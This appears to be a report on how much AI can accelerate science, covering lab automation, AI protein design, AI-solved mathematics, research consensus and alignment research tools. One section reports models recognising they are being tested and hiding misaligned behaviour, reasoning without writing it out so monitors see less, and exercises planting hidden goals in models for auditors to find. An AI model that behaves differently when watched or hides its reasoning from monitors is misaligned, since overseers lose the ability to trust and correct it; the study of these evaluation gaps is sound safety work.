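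The examples show how much the measured speed-up depends on the comparison. One AI system wrote an encyclopedia-style article in eight minutes. Human editors report taking 10 to 40 hours over such an article, so the speed-up is between 75 and 300 times. In chemistry, an automated system ran 688 experiments in eight days. A person would have needed about half a day for each, which gives a factor of roughly 40. But the system handled 16 samples at once and ran through the night, and no single experiment went 40 times as fast. Experiments that must be done one after another would have gained nothing from handling samples in parallel.

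To see what the factors mean for a whole project, Hebenstreit and colleagues use a simple formula:

total time = (time that AI can compress / speed-up factor) + time that nothing can compress

By Amdahl's law, the part of a project that cannot be sped up limits how much AI can shorten the whole project. In one example, a three-year project has 24 months of cognitive work and 12 months in the laboratory, including three months of waiting for biological processes such as cell growth.

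| What AI speeds up | Months | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 36 | 1 |
| Cognitive and laboratory work, 2 times each | 19.5 | 1.8 |
| Cognitive work only, 100 times | 12.2 | 3 |
| Cognitive work 100 times, laboratory work 25 times | 3.6 | 10 |

In the last row, the three months of biological waiting make up 83% of the project, up from 8%. The tenfold speed-up depends heavily on this three-month figure. If nine of the twelve laboratory months were biological waiting, the project would take 9.4 months with the same AI, an overall speed-up of less than fourfold.

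Approvals and publication create a larger problem for the estimate, because the model treats them as cognitive work that AI could do 100 times as fast. Ethics approval takes 50 to 138 days on average, according to figures Hebenstreit and colleagues collected, and papers are published in a journal an average of 199 days after they first appear online. Together these take eight to eleven months, more than twice the 3.6 months the model allows for the entire project. Very little of that time is spent working. In one study peer review took 17 weeks, although reviewers spend only about six hours on a review in each round. AI could write a review in minutes, but the author would still have to wait unless the journal changed its procedure.

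Hebenstreit and colleagues showed their upper values to eight senior biomedical researchers. All seven who rated experiment design thought the value was too high, and seven of eight thought the same about running experiments. To explain their doubts, one described leading a project that needed blood samples from 200 people, and another pointed to experiments that measure an effect three months after a treatment. They found large gains more believable for ethics approval and for writing papers. Eight people are too few to settle the question, and they were judging AI systems that do not exist yet, but they know where the time went in their own projects. Those projects took 72 months on average, twice as long as the example.

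The biologist Blekhman is more sceptical in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*. Winning a grant takes 12 to 18 months, recruiting patients can take years, and breeding mice with the right genes takes many months. If reading papers and forming hypotheses make up 5% of a project, doing them 100 times as fast saves less than 5% of the project's time. Hebenstreit and colleagues put cognitive work at about 70%, but much of the difference comes from what each counts. Their 70% includes data analysis and writing, which AI can already speed up, but also the months a paper spends with a journal.

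Blekhman's best example suggests that people can remove some of these delays without AI. Capable, a company in San Francisco, announced a laboratory that goes from an AI-designed drug to experimental data in 24 hours. Only one of its six modules uses AI to design drugs. The company saved the time by building its own animal facility, getting its procedures approved in advance and keeping veterinarians on standby. Mice still age at the same rate, so a result after 24 hours cannot show what a drug does over a year. But the example does show that approval doesn't have to hold up a project that is already underway.

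Tests on people are harder to reorganise. Staged trials of a new drug can take a decade, and Tomašev and colleagues note that the inflation-adjusted cost of developing one has doubled about every nine years, despite better computers and faster screening. They also point out that AI could make recruitment harder if it helps researchers design treatments for ever narrower groups of patients, because each trial would have fewer people to draw on. By contrast, the price of reading a human genome has fallen by several orders of magnitude, so many laboratories can now do what once took an international project.

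Hebenstreit and colleagues estimated how much faster AI could carry out today's methods, and deliberately did not predict whether simulations will replace experiments. AlphaFold has already replaced experiments for many protein structures, so AI could speed up some fields by more than 25-fold. The 25-fold figure is closer to a ceiling for fields where no such replacement turns up.

### Automated laboratories and designed proteins

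In some laboratories, robots already carry out experiments that an AI system has chosen. OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected the language model GPT-5 to one such laboratory to improve a method of making proteins without living cells. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* describes the results as measurable and the limitations as significant.

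The best figures from 2026 concern binders, small proteins that attach to a chosen target, as many medicines do. Finding a binder usually takes a specialist weeks or months, according to Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026). In *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude*, Shanehsazzadeh (2026) gave two of Anthropic's Claude models a 16,000-word guide to the work, a computing budget and 24 to 48 hours. People chose the targets and ordered the finished designs. Claude did everything in between, including choosing where on each target the binder should attach. Two outside laboratories then made and measured the designs. Of the 1,320 designs with usable measurements, 354 (27%) bound their target.

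In November 2026 OpenAI announced similar work in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, with evidence of binding for all five targets. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), includes the detailed counts. GPT-6.2 designed the binders' three-dimensional shapes, while specialised protein models supplied the sequences and picked the candidates for testing. The OpenAI models also redesigned parts of existing antibodies, which is easier because a working example already exists.

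| Design task | Tested | Bound | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2: new binders for five targets | 322 | 35 | 10.9% |
| OpenAI: new binding loops for six nanobodies (small antibodies) | 182 | 128 | 70% |
| OpenAI: redesigned sections of five medical antibodies | 272 | 179 | 66% |
| Claude: new binders for 15 targets | 1,320 | 354 | 27% |

These hit rates can't be used to rank the systems, because targets differ in difficulty. Adaptyv Bio, one of the two laboratories that tested Claude's designs, found that hit rates varied widely between targets, with no binders for one of them. OpenAI points out that its rate also depends on how strictly people filter designs before testing and on what they count as binding. RFdiffusion, a specialised model from 2023, reached 19% in its original paper, and the general-purpose GPT-6.2 did not exceed that rate.

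Shanehsazzadeh notes that early campaigns tested between 10,000 and 100,000 designs to find a few binders. At a hit rate of 11%, a laboratory can expect about one binder for every nine designs it tests, and at 27% about one for every four. AI saves laboratory time here mainly by making most tests unnecessary. Specialised protein models had achieved much of that reduction before language models were involved, and Claude used those models as tools. Claude itself replaced the weeks or months of specialist labour.

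This kind of software is still improving quickly. Rosetta Commons' *Next Generation Generative Model Unlocks de novo Designs at Scale* (2026) describes an Nvidia model that is 30 to 60 times as fast as RFdiffusion. The model found binders for 68% of 127 targets in a search through more than a million designs. These improvements don't shorten the later tests that a new drug has to pass.

### What counts as an instrument in alignment research?

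Alignment researchers study AI models, so their instruments are tools that show what a model is doing or would do. Test suites put a model into fixed situations and score its behaviour. Automated auditing tools use one AI model to invent situations for another and flag bad behaviour. Interpretability tools read a model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes internally to produce each word.

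All of these are software, and researchers revise them faster than anyone could upgrade a physical detector such as LIGO, whose upgrade took five years. Anthropic released Petri, an auditing tool, in October 2025. By January 2026, according to Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, Petri had a second version with 70 new scenarios and better protection against models that notice they are in a test. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report a similar case in interpretability. Earlier that year, Anthropic had introduced the Jacobian lens, a method for reading which concepts a model is using partway through its computation. By October, the pair had a more reliable version that works as a direct replacement, and they published the code, so other researchers could use it at once.

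Another tool from 2026 translates activations into ordinary language. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a language model together. The first turns a list of activations into a short text, and the second tries to rebuild the original numbers from the text alone. If the rebuilt numbers are close to the originals, the text must have carried much of their information. Anthropic used the tool to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases in which the model's activations represented the situation as a test, although its written output did not mention this. In principle, a text could help rebuild the numbers without being true, because the training does not directly reward truth. The researchers therefore checked their findings with independent methods.

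*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) sets out which of these instruments Anthropic's interpretability team now prioritises. The team had long aimed to fully understand the mechanisms inside a model by breaking it into understandable parts and describing how they work together. That has proved difficult, and the team now concentrates on safety work that could produce benefits within about 18 months. Translating internal activity into text is proving tractable, and Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools on deployed models. The team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

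Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made much the same move a year earlier, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Two leading teams have now stopped treating the field's most ambitious instrument as their main goal. Their experience suggests that short development cycles improve tools that already work, but that writing code faster may not be enough to produce a tool nobody knows how to build.

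### Which delays do software instruments keep?

Building software instruments avoids several of the delays that slowed earlier fields, such as digging tunnels, breeding animals or growing crystals. Every laboratory can also get a new tool the day it is released. The two decades that DNA nanotechnology researchers waited for better laboratory equipment are therefore a poor guide to how long alignment researchers will wait for their tools. AI agents can also do much of the measuring. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata proposes studying a network's own components directly and using many agents to run the experiments that test each explanation.

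Researchers still need time to find out whether an instrument works. Weber's cylinders seemed to detect gravitational waves, and other groups took several years to show that they had not. Cammarata argues that interpretability researchers made a comparable mistake. Much of the field came to believe that single neurons mix unrelated concepts, partly because the last layer of an early image model looked incoherent. In Cammarata's account, flaws in that model's design caused most of the trouble and weak tools exaggerated it. With ordinary improvements to the design, 99% to 100% of the neurons in the layer become easy to interpret. Cammarata offers this account as a working hypothesis. If it is right, a misreading of early evidence led many researchers to build tools for untangling networks that were never very tangled, and fast software did not prevent the mistake.

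In 2010, a small group at LIGO secretly added a fake signal to the data to check whether the analysts would find it, and they did. Alignment researchers do something similar when they train a model to have a hidden goal and ask others to discover it. In one such exercise, covered in March 2025 by the research digest *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a team with access to the model's training data found the goal, but a team that could only exchange messages with the model failed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used this type of test to evaluate their own tool. AI agents equipped with it did better than agents without it, and could succeed even when they had no access to the training data.

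Exercises like these can run in days, and AI can run many of them. Their weakness is that people plant the hidden goal on purpose. A goal that arises by accident in ordinary training may look different inside the model, so an instrument that finds planted goals may miss accidental ones. Tomašev and colleagues describe the same gap between simulations and reality in the natural sciences, and advise researchers to use simulations to filter ideas, not to fully replace real tests.

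Alignment research also faces a delay that crystallographers never did, because the models it studies keep changing. A structure that entered the Protein Data Bank in 1971 still describes the same protein, but a finding about one AI model may not hold for the next, which may arrive a few months later. When Anthropic ran its existing tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the rate of misaligned behaviour was 0%, but the model had become much better at recognising tests. Nanda and colleagues recount that when researchers found the activation pattern associated with this recognition and subtracted it, the rate rose to about 8%. In this case, interpretability quickly fixed a measurement problem that the model's improvement had caused.

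A similar problem now affects the simplest instrument, reading the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than an earlier model's. AI progress thus speeds up the making of instruments but also shortens how long they stay useful. If tools improve twice as fast and become obsolete twice as fast, researchers may be no better equipped than before.

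The changing subject makes it harder to build anything like the Protein Data Bank. AlphaFold learned from protein structures that experiments had already established. The equivalent for alignment would be a large archive of models whose real goals are known, together with their activations. Researchers can make such models on demand, probably far more cheaply than a crystallographer can find a structure, so AI might fill an archive in a few years. But researchers know a model's goals only if they planted them. Nobody can yet measure the goals of the models that companies release well enough to use the results as the right answers.

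## Can AI supply the new concepts that past fields waited for?

Nobody can yet measure an AI model's goals, partly because researchers disagree about what it means for a model to have a goal. Better instruments cannot settle that disagreement. Some older fields got stuck in a similar way, with plenty of data and able people but no good way to say what they were looking for.

In 2026 AI systems became very good at solving problems that someone had already stated clearly enough for others to recognise an answer. There is much less evidence about whether they can state new problems, which requires finding the concepts that make the right question possible to ask.

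### How long did fields wait for the right question?

Telephone and telegraph engineers long assumed that sending a message over a noisy line with fewer errors required sending it more slowly. In 1928 Ralph Hartley of Bell Labs proposed measuring information by how many different messages the sender could have chosen. Twenty years later Claude Shannon, also at Bell Labs, extended the measure to messages that are not all equally likely. This let him define a line's capacity, and he proved that a sender transmitting at any rate below it can make errors as rare as desired without slowing down further.

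Shannon's 1948 proof showed that good codes existed but did not provide practical ones. It gave engineers an exact limit to measure any code against, but they did not get close to that limit in practice until turbo codes appeared in 1993. Today's AI systems might have cut those 45 years to a few. It is harder to see what anyone would have asked them to do in 1930, when nobody had defined channel capacity.

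Astronomers studying Mercury's orbit had a clear problem to work on, but they were looking for a planet when they needed a new theory of gravity. In 1859 Urbain Le Verrier reported that the orbit was turning slightly faster than Newton's law of gravity allowed. Astronomers searched for an undiscovered planet that might be pulling on Mercury, but there wasn't one. Albert Einstein began work on a new theory of gravity in 1907 and realised in 1912 that it had to describe gravity as the curvature of space and time. In November 1915 he had the final equations, which accounted for Mercury's orbit.

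That wait lasted 56 years, and a faster search for the planet would not have shortened it. Bernhard Riemann had worked out the mathematics of curved spaces in 1854, so the missing piece was the idea of applying it to gravity. Once Einstein had written down the equations, Karl Schwarzschild found an exact solution within weeks.

### Four old problems that AI solved in 2026

Mathematics and theoretical computer science have long lists of stated problems, and in 2026 AI solved many of them, including the Riemann hypothesis. Four cases show how AI and people divided the work.

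| Problem | Posed | Solved | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit distance conjecture | 1946 | May 2026 | Simplified and generalised the AI's proof |
| Jacobian conjecture | 1939 | July 2026 | Prompted the question and explained the answer afterwards |
| Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture | 2009 | November 2026 | Built and ran the research system, then wrote a guide to the proof |
| Minimum spanning tree in linear time | Decades ago | November 2026 | Checked, simplified and clarified the AI's ideas |

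The unit distance problem asks how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid of the right size gives slightly more than n pairs. Paul Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better, meaning that for every positive ε, however small, the number of pairs stays below n^(1+ε) once n is large enough. An internal OpenAI model proved this false. Alon, Bloom and colleagues give a shorter version of the proof in *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, with an ε of about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. The improvement on the grid is tiny, but any fixed ε above zero is enough to refute the conjecture.

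The points of Erdős's grid belong to a number system, the whole numbers extended with the square root of −1, and number theorists know many larger systems of the same kind. Will Sawin, one of the mathematicians who studied the proof, explains that there is no gain over the grid from the obvious next step, using the points of one larger system instead, so there was little to encourage anyone to continue. The model achieved a gain by using an infinite sequence of ever larger systems. Jacob Tsimerman had thought of letting the systems grow when he once looked for a counterexample, but considered it a "very scary dynamic" that often fails.

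The Jacobian conjecture is about maps built from polynomials, which are formulas that use only addition and multiplication. It held that if such a map can be reversed near every point, it can be reversed everywhere. Anthropic's Claude Fable did the work that led to a counterexample in three dimensions, a short formula that sends three different points to the same place. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) confirmed the counterexample by computer in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, on the day Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced it. The two-dimensional case remains open.

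Terence Tao worked through the example in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on his blog What's new. The counterexample is extremely quick to verify, but Tao thinks brute force would have been very unlikely to find it. The formula works only if 1,329 coefficients cancel, and it uses polynomials of degree seven in three variables, which in general have only 120 coefficients to adjust. Mathematicians have since found a geometric reason for most of this. A cubic polynomial usually splits into three simple factors, so there are three ways to write it as one simple factor times a quadratic. A map that multiplies the two parts therefore sends three inputs to one output. Tao still has no fully satisfactory explanation for one step of the construction.

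The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture came from asking whether quantum computers can answer yes-or-no questions about random data by reading exponentially fewer bits than ordinary computers need. Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis reduced this question to one about polynomials. They conjectured that if a low-degree polynomial always stays between 0 and 1 and is not nearly constant, at least one of its inputs must have a substantial influence on its value. If so, an ordinary computer could imitate the quantum one by repeatedly reading the most influential bit.

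*A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (PSI, 2026) reports that a research system at the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI), running an unreleased Anthropic model, had a complete proof on the third day of a run. The system later improved the result twice while working on related problems. The proof builds on earlier human ideas. *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* (Blanc, Docter and colleagues, 2026) divides it into four steps and relates each to existing work. Blanc, Docter and colleagues had proved a special case themselves in August. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) thinks people would very likely have proved the whole conjecture given some more years.

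A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. Computer scientists wanted a method for finding one that needs no random choices and whose running time grows only in proportion to the size of the network. They already had a method that used random choices, and had come very close to one that didn't. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song presented one in *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (2026). The three say that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", namely OpenAI's 6.2 Astra, in a statement quoted in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026).

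### Did any of these results introduce a new concept?

The unit distance result is the oldest of the four and the most discussed by outside mathematicians. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, told Scientific American that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming" (*OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*). Thomas Bloom, who runs a website on Erdős's problems, lists four things a person would have needed to find the counterexample, and few people, if any, had them all: time to spend on the problem, a serious wish to disprove a conjecture that Erdős believed, faith in larger number systems, and knowledge of a specialised part of number theory.

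Melanie Matchett Wood believes that experts like those who studied the proof would have found a counterexample themselves if they had met a month earlier to look for one and had worked on it for about as long as they spent on the AI's solution. If she is right, the problem stayed open for 80 years for lack of attention, not for lack of a concept. This matters for historical estimates because past fields may have spent part of their waiting time short of attention too, and AI can supply attention in huge quantities.

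Other mathematicians have already built on the model's method, which put known tools to a new use. Smithsonian Magazine reports that Bloom, Sawin and their colleagues used similar techniques to settle the sum-product conjecture, another Erdős problem, posed in the 1970s. Bloom had thought about that problem before, and said people try harder once they know that something might be possible. The remaining three results are much newer. By early December 2026, the Aaronson–Ambainis proof had been public for a month and the spanning tree algorithm for less than two weeks, which is too short a time to tell whether their ideas will spread.

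Better candidates for new concepts come from the several hundred manuscripts that OpenAI released on 6 October. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company gave its model about 4,000 major open problems and announced results on 372, including full solutions to 63% of those. Only 78 of the 372 were counterexamples.

An OpenAI model proved that at least six colours are needed to colour every point of a flat surface so that no two points exactly one unit apart share a colour. Mathematicians already knew that the minimum was between five and seven. The model proved that if any five-colouring exists, then so does a more orderly kind, called a weak measurable colouring, and that the orderly kind is impossible. Gasarch (2026), in *Conjectures that I thought would not be proved in my lifetime....were*, had at first assumed that the result came from searching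 for a larger version of the 1,581-point network used to rule out four colours. Mathematicians had studied measurable colourings for decades, but using the weak kind to reach a conclusion about all colourings was new. Gasarch describes it as a new approach to a problem on which searching had reached its limits.

The AI proof of the unique games conjecture, which concerns how hard it is even to approximate the best answer to certain problems, is a stronger example of an AI supplying a new concept. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz has spent much of her career working towards this result. In messages published on Aaronson's blog *Shtetl-Optimized*, she describes the proof as very badly written and says that it "invents a completely new bizarre code", meaning a way of encoding data so that a few spot checks reveal errors. She suspects that another proof may exist that uses a more natural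 code. If so, the AI's code may prove unnecessary, but the model still constructed something that specialists did not recognise.

AI has also sometimes solved problems without the concepts people expected to need, so researchers who believe their field needs a new theory may be wrong. Ketan Mulmuley's Geometric Complexity Theory programme was meant to use advanced geometry to answer a question about how hard it is to compute a quantity called the permanent. In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that settles the question without using the programme. Aaronson notes that both proofs end with diagonalisation, one of the oldest techniques in the subject.

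### The abstraction barrier

According to the "abstraction barrier" argument, AI systems trained on human work will stay within human concepts. A language model learns from text that people wrote using the concepts they had. Developers then train it by rewarding it for solving problems that people have stated. A concept nobody has yet formed is in neither the text nor the problems, so nothing in the training pushes the model towards it. For example, a model trained only on what physicists wrote before 1905 might have tried to explain the anomaly in Mercury's orbit by suggesting hundreds of places to look for an unseen planet, rather than by proposing that spacetime is curved.

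*Does AI speed up research?*, an essay Iyer wrote before the autumn results, makes a practical version of the case. Iyer argues that AI synthesises and links known ideas, which so far has not produced new solutions to ambiguous problems. Developers cannot easily train AI to judge better what to study, because they cannot rerun the history of science as a practice environment. Iyer borrows a comparison from researchers at METR, a group that evaluates AI systems. An AI agent is like a robot that picks every apple up to a certain height, including some that people missed, but cannot reach the higher ones even if it is run again.

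Defenders of AI reply that nothing in principle limits it to the best human insight. People also learn from earlier work, as Einstein did when he took the mathematics of curvature from Riemann. Training by trial and error also rewards whatever works, even if no person has thought of it, which is how game-playing systems found Go strategies that surprised professionals. Genewein and colleagues treat human-level intelligence as one point on a scale that continues well beyond it, but they warn that nobody knows when obstacles will slow progress along that scale. A forecaster cannot infer from the lack of a barrier in principle how long a particular concept will take to arrive.

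Timothy Gowers, writing alongside Bloom and Wood, suggests treating this as a question of degree. He proposes measuring a proof's difficulty by the shortest series of hints from which an expert could work out the rest. For the unit distance problem, the hints might be to look for a counterexample, to generalise the best known construction, and to try a growing sequence of number systems. Gowers thinks the full list would be fairly short. Some famous proofs by people would need a much longer list, because they contain several surprising ideas with no obvious connection to the problem.

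Gowers measures how far away an idea is by the number of yes-or-no hints needed to reach it, and each hint that has to be guessed doubles the work. If the computing power available for a search grew tenfold a year, blind guessing would gain only a little over three hints a year, so an idea 20 hints further away would take six years to reach. Neither AI systems nor people guess blindly, though, and Gowers saw no sign that the model explored much less efficiently than a mathematician would. In May he bet that AI would soon solve many problems that nobody could dismiss in hindsight as easier than expected.

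The October results support that bet. They include a proof of a conjecture by Erdős and Pál Turán about evenly spaced numbers. Mathematicians had proved it for three numbers in 2020, and Gasarch thought they might eventually prove it for four but no more. The AI proved it for every length.

A strong version of the abstraction barrier, on which AI can only rearrange what people have already put together, is therefore hard to maintain. The most direct evidence against it is the unfamiliar code in the unique games proof. A weaker version is that AI does not decide which questions are worth asking. The evidence doesn't settle this, because all 372 results answer questions that people had already written down. Daniel Litt, another of the mathematicians who examined the unit distance proof, observes that the best independent AI mathematics has come from working through lists of problems and solving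 some of them, whereas a mathematician picks a few questions out of curiosity and tries to understand them deeply.

### Interpreting results outside mathematics

Outside mathematics, new concepts often begin when someone works out what a set of results means. Mitchener and colleagues (2025), in *Kosmos*, provide one measure of how well AI does this. Their system, also called Kosmos, receives a dataset and a broad research aim, spends up to 12 hours reading papers and running analyses, and then writes a report. Independent scientists checked 102 statements from its reports and found that about 86% of those based on data analysis were accurate, compared with 82% of those based on the literature and 58% of those that combined findings into an interpretation.

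These figures describe a system from 2025. Models have become far more capable since, but the mathematical results do not show how much they have improved at interpreting data. A computer can check each step of a proof, so a model can try again when a step is wrong. A model interpreting a biological dataset has no such check and may have to wait for a new experiment. Iyer allows for this difference in the essay, expecting AI to have more trouble with the hardest ideas in fields where researchers cannot easily verify an answer.

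### Are alignment's central problems well stated?

Parts of alignment research already resemble a list of open problems. For example, when researchers train a model to have a hidden goal and ask others to find it, everyone agrees on what counts as success, and a program can score the attempts. AI's record in mathematics suggests that progress on such outcome-gradable tasks could be very fast.

Other problems have a clear description but no agreed test. In 2021 the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit group, described a problem called eliciting latent knowledge. Suppose an AI system guards a diamond and predicts what the cameras will show. If a thief tampers with the cameras, the system may know that the diamond is gone while the picture still looks normal. The problem is to train the system to report what it knows rather than what a person watching the cameras would believe. The group proposed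 training methods and then tried to imagine how each could fail. A proof checker cannot find these failures, because nobody has defined mathematically what it means for a system to know something.

Alignment researchers disagree about how much of their field is waiting for new concepts. Those who favour practical work on current models expect to make progress on problems they can already measure, and to sharpen the vaguer ones as they go. Those who think alignment needs decades of work that can't be done in parallel believe the field still lacks its central concepts, much as engineers lacked a definition of capacity in 1930. If they are right, AI could solve every problem on the current list without solving the main one, just as a more thorough search of the sky near Mercury would not have helped astronomers explain its orbit.

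The difference has a large effect on the estimate. In the 30-year example used earlier to illustrate Amdahl's law, finding concepts took six years and AI made that step twice as fast. A factor of two is about right if people spend three of the six years stating problems, which AI does not speed up, and three solving them, which AI makes almost instant. If stating the problems takes five of the six years, AI can make the whole step at most 1.2 times as fast.

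Some of alignment's delay may also come from a shortage of attention, as it did with the unit distance problem. Few people have worked on alignment's foundations, and each tends to follow one direction for years. Tsimerman thinks AI's advantage may be partly that it can explore unpromising directions for longer than a mathematician could without getting overwhelmed. AI could revisit directions that alignment researchers abandoned too early, or bring in tools from fields they do not know. But it would need some way to recognise success, which still requires a clear statement of the problem.

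Turning a vague problem into a formal one risks changing the problem. About 42% of OpenAI's October results came with a complete computer-checked proof, but Leech and colleagues noted a few days later that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Mathematicians can compare the two because the original statements are already precise. A proof that an AI system does what its users intend would depend on a formal definition of intention, and a computer could verify every step without showing that the definition was a good one.

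AI may come to help with definitions too. Gowers guesses that it will soon reach a high level at building theories, formulating definitions and asking interesting questions. In alignment, this would be supported if an AI system proposed a definition and researchers used it to pose problems they could not have posed before.

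## Can AI help a research community agree sooner?

A new definition or theory changes a field only when other researchers begin to use it. Agreement lets them divide up the work, because each can rely on results that others have checked. It also helps funders and students decide which problems to take seriously. In the earlier 30-year example, reaching agreement took six years and AI did not shorten it, so it made up about half of the time left after AI shortened other stages.

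AI may speed up one kind of agreement much more than another. Researchers can accept that a result is true without understanding why, and they can accept every result and still disagree about which problems matter. Kuhn thought a field had to agree on which problems matter before it could mature.

### What changes when a leading scientist dies?

The physicist Max Planck wrote that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die and a new generation grows up with it. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) tested a version of this idea in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* They identified 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still doing research, at an average age of 61. They then used an algorithm that groups papers by topic to identify 3,076 small subfields in which these scientists had recently worked, and compared those subfields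 with 31,142 similar ones whose leading scientists were still alive.

After a death, the scientist's former co-authors published 20.7% fewer papers in the subfield than the comparison would predict, and everyone else published 8.6% more. Within five years, the extra papers made up for the missing ones. The increase was largest for influential work, with about 38% more papers that later ranked in the top 1% by citations. Most of the authors behind the increase were new to the subfield rather than established rivals of the dead scientist.

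Few of the 452 had the formal power to keep newcomers out. In their last five years, only three sat on panels that reviewed applications for US government medical research grants, and another three edited journals. Outsiders seem to have stayed away because challenging someone so accomplished looked unpromising. Most of the growth came in subfields that had lost an especially eminent scientist.

These results give some support to the generational explanation for slow fields. But an increase of 8.6% suggests that eminent scientists discourage newcomers rather than shut them out. The newcomers also brought fresh ideas without overturning the old ones. Azoulay and colleagues note that earlier studies found little evidence that established scientists are slower to accept revolutionary theories. Their data come from biomedicine, which already had a shared framework, so the results are weak evidence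 about a field like alignment that still lacks one.

AI could help outsiders by teaching them a field's methods quickly and repeating its main experiments cheaply. It would do less to reduce the career risk of contradicting a widely respected researcher.

### Why do large fields keep citing the same papers?

Growth can also make a field harder to change. In *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (2021), Chu and Evans analysed 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. They compared years when a subject produced few papers with years when it produced many.

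| Measure | 1,000 papers a year | 100,000 papers a year |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between the rankings of the 50 most-cited papers in one year and the next | 0.25 | 0.74 |
| Share of new papers that disrupt earlier work | 49% | 13% |
| Typical time for a paper to reach the top 0.1% by citations, if it ever does | 9 years | under 1 year |

A correlation of 1 would mean the ranking never changed. A paper counts as disruptive if later papers tend to cite it without citing the work it built on.

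Chu and Evans think that overloaded readers judge new papers by how they relate to famous ones, so authors tie their work to those famous papers. New ideas also compete with one another, and few hold researchers' attention long enough to spread gradually. The rare paper that becomes famous in a large field does so almost immediately.

The data cannot show that the number of papers causes all this, because fields also get older as they grow, although size still mattered after Chu and Evans controlled for time. The measure of disruption is also crude. Narayanan and Kapoor point out in *Could AI slow science?* that AlphaFold was not disruptive by a similar measure. If Chu and Evans are right, though, a large increase in AI-written papers could make a field look more settled while making it less able to correct its mistakes.

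### More than a thousand years of agreement on the wrong answer

Astronomers agreed for more than a thousand years that the Sun moves around the Earth. Their model predicted the planets' positions well, because they could correct its errors by adding epicycles, small circles that a planet traces as it travels along a larger one. Nicolaus Copernicus published a Sun-centred alternative in 1543 but persuaded few astronomers. In 1610 Galileo Galilei reported that he had used a telescope to see four moons orbiting Jupiter, so not everything in the sky circled the Earth. Most astronomers changed their minds over the following decades.

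*How long would it take to solve the ASI alignment problem?* treats the telescope as the turning point in astronomers' acceptance of the Sun-centred model. The article is from a website that warns against building artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more able than any human. Narayanan and Kapoor credit theory instead, because the Sun-centred model was much simpler than the Earth-centred one and about equally accurate. The telescope and the theory both seem to have mattered. Copernicus's theory had been available for 67 years before Galileo's telescope observations gave astronomers a strong new reason to consider it. But the moons he saw around Jupiter did not prove it, since they also fitted a compromise in which the planets circle the Sun and the Sun circles the Earth. Johannes Kepler's elliptical orbits helped settle the matter by making the Sun-centred model more accurate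 as well as simpler.

Faster agreement would not have helped the astronomers of 1500, who already agreed on a wrong theory. The article on ASI uses their example to argue that alignment researchers will probably do the same, and that the evidence against their theory may come only when a superintelligent AI kills everyone. On this view, even 300 years of study would probably not be enough unless researchers could test their theory on superintelligent systems and survive the failures.

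This argument depends on how much researchers can learn from weaker AI systems. Experiments can expose a method's flaws if they already appear in today's models, and researchers can then safely change their minds. But if some flaws appear only in far more capable systems, researchers who agreed early might stop looking for them.

### A proof that mathematicians accepted in a day

The best evidence that AI can shorten the wait for agreement comes from mathematics, where computers can check proofs. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack balls. The proof relied on long computer calculations, and after several years the referees reported that they were 99% certain it was correct but could not check everything. Hales then led a project that verified every step by computer and finished in 2014, 16 years after the announcement.

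The same process took a day for the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof, found with Anthropic's Claude, as 17 million lines of code in the formal language Lean. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the statement and proof were correct. Mathlib is a shared library of mathematics written in Lean.

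Every step of a Lean proof has to follow from definitions, axioms and earlier steps by fixed rules, and a small program called the kernel checks each one. Readers therefore don't have to trust the person or AI that wrote the proof, but they still have to trust the kernel and check that the code proves the right statement. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had published four tests for AI-generated Lean proofs eight days earlier, according to 新智元's *黎曼猜想迎来大结局！Lean官方认证：Claude证明无误* (2026).

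| Question | How the communities answered it |
|---|---|
| Does the formal statement match the Riemann hypothesis? | Mathlib already contained the statement, and experts in Lean and number theory had examined it carefully |
| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same proof file |
| Does the code prove that exact statement? | They wrote the statement in a separate file that uses only Mathlib, and two independent tools found that it matched |
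| Is the proof valid? | Lean's kernel and several independently written checkers accepted it |

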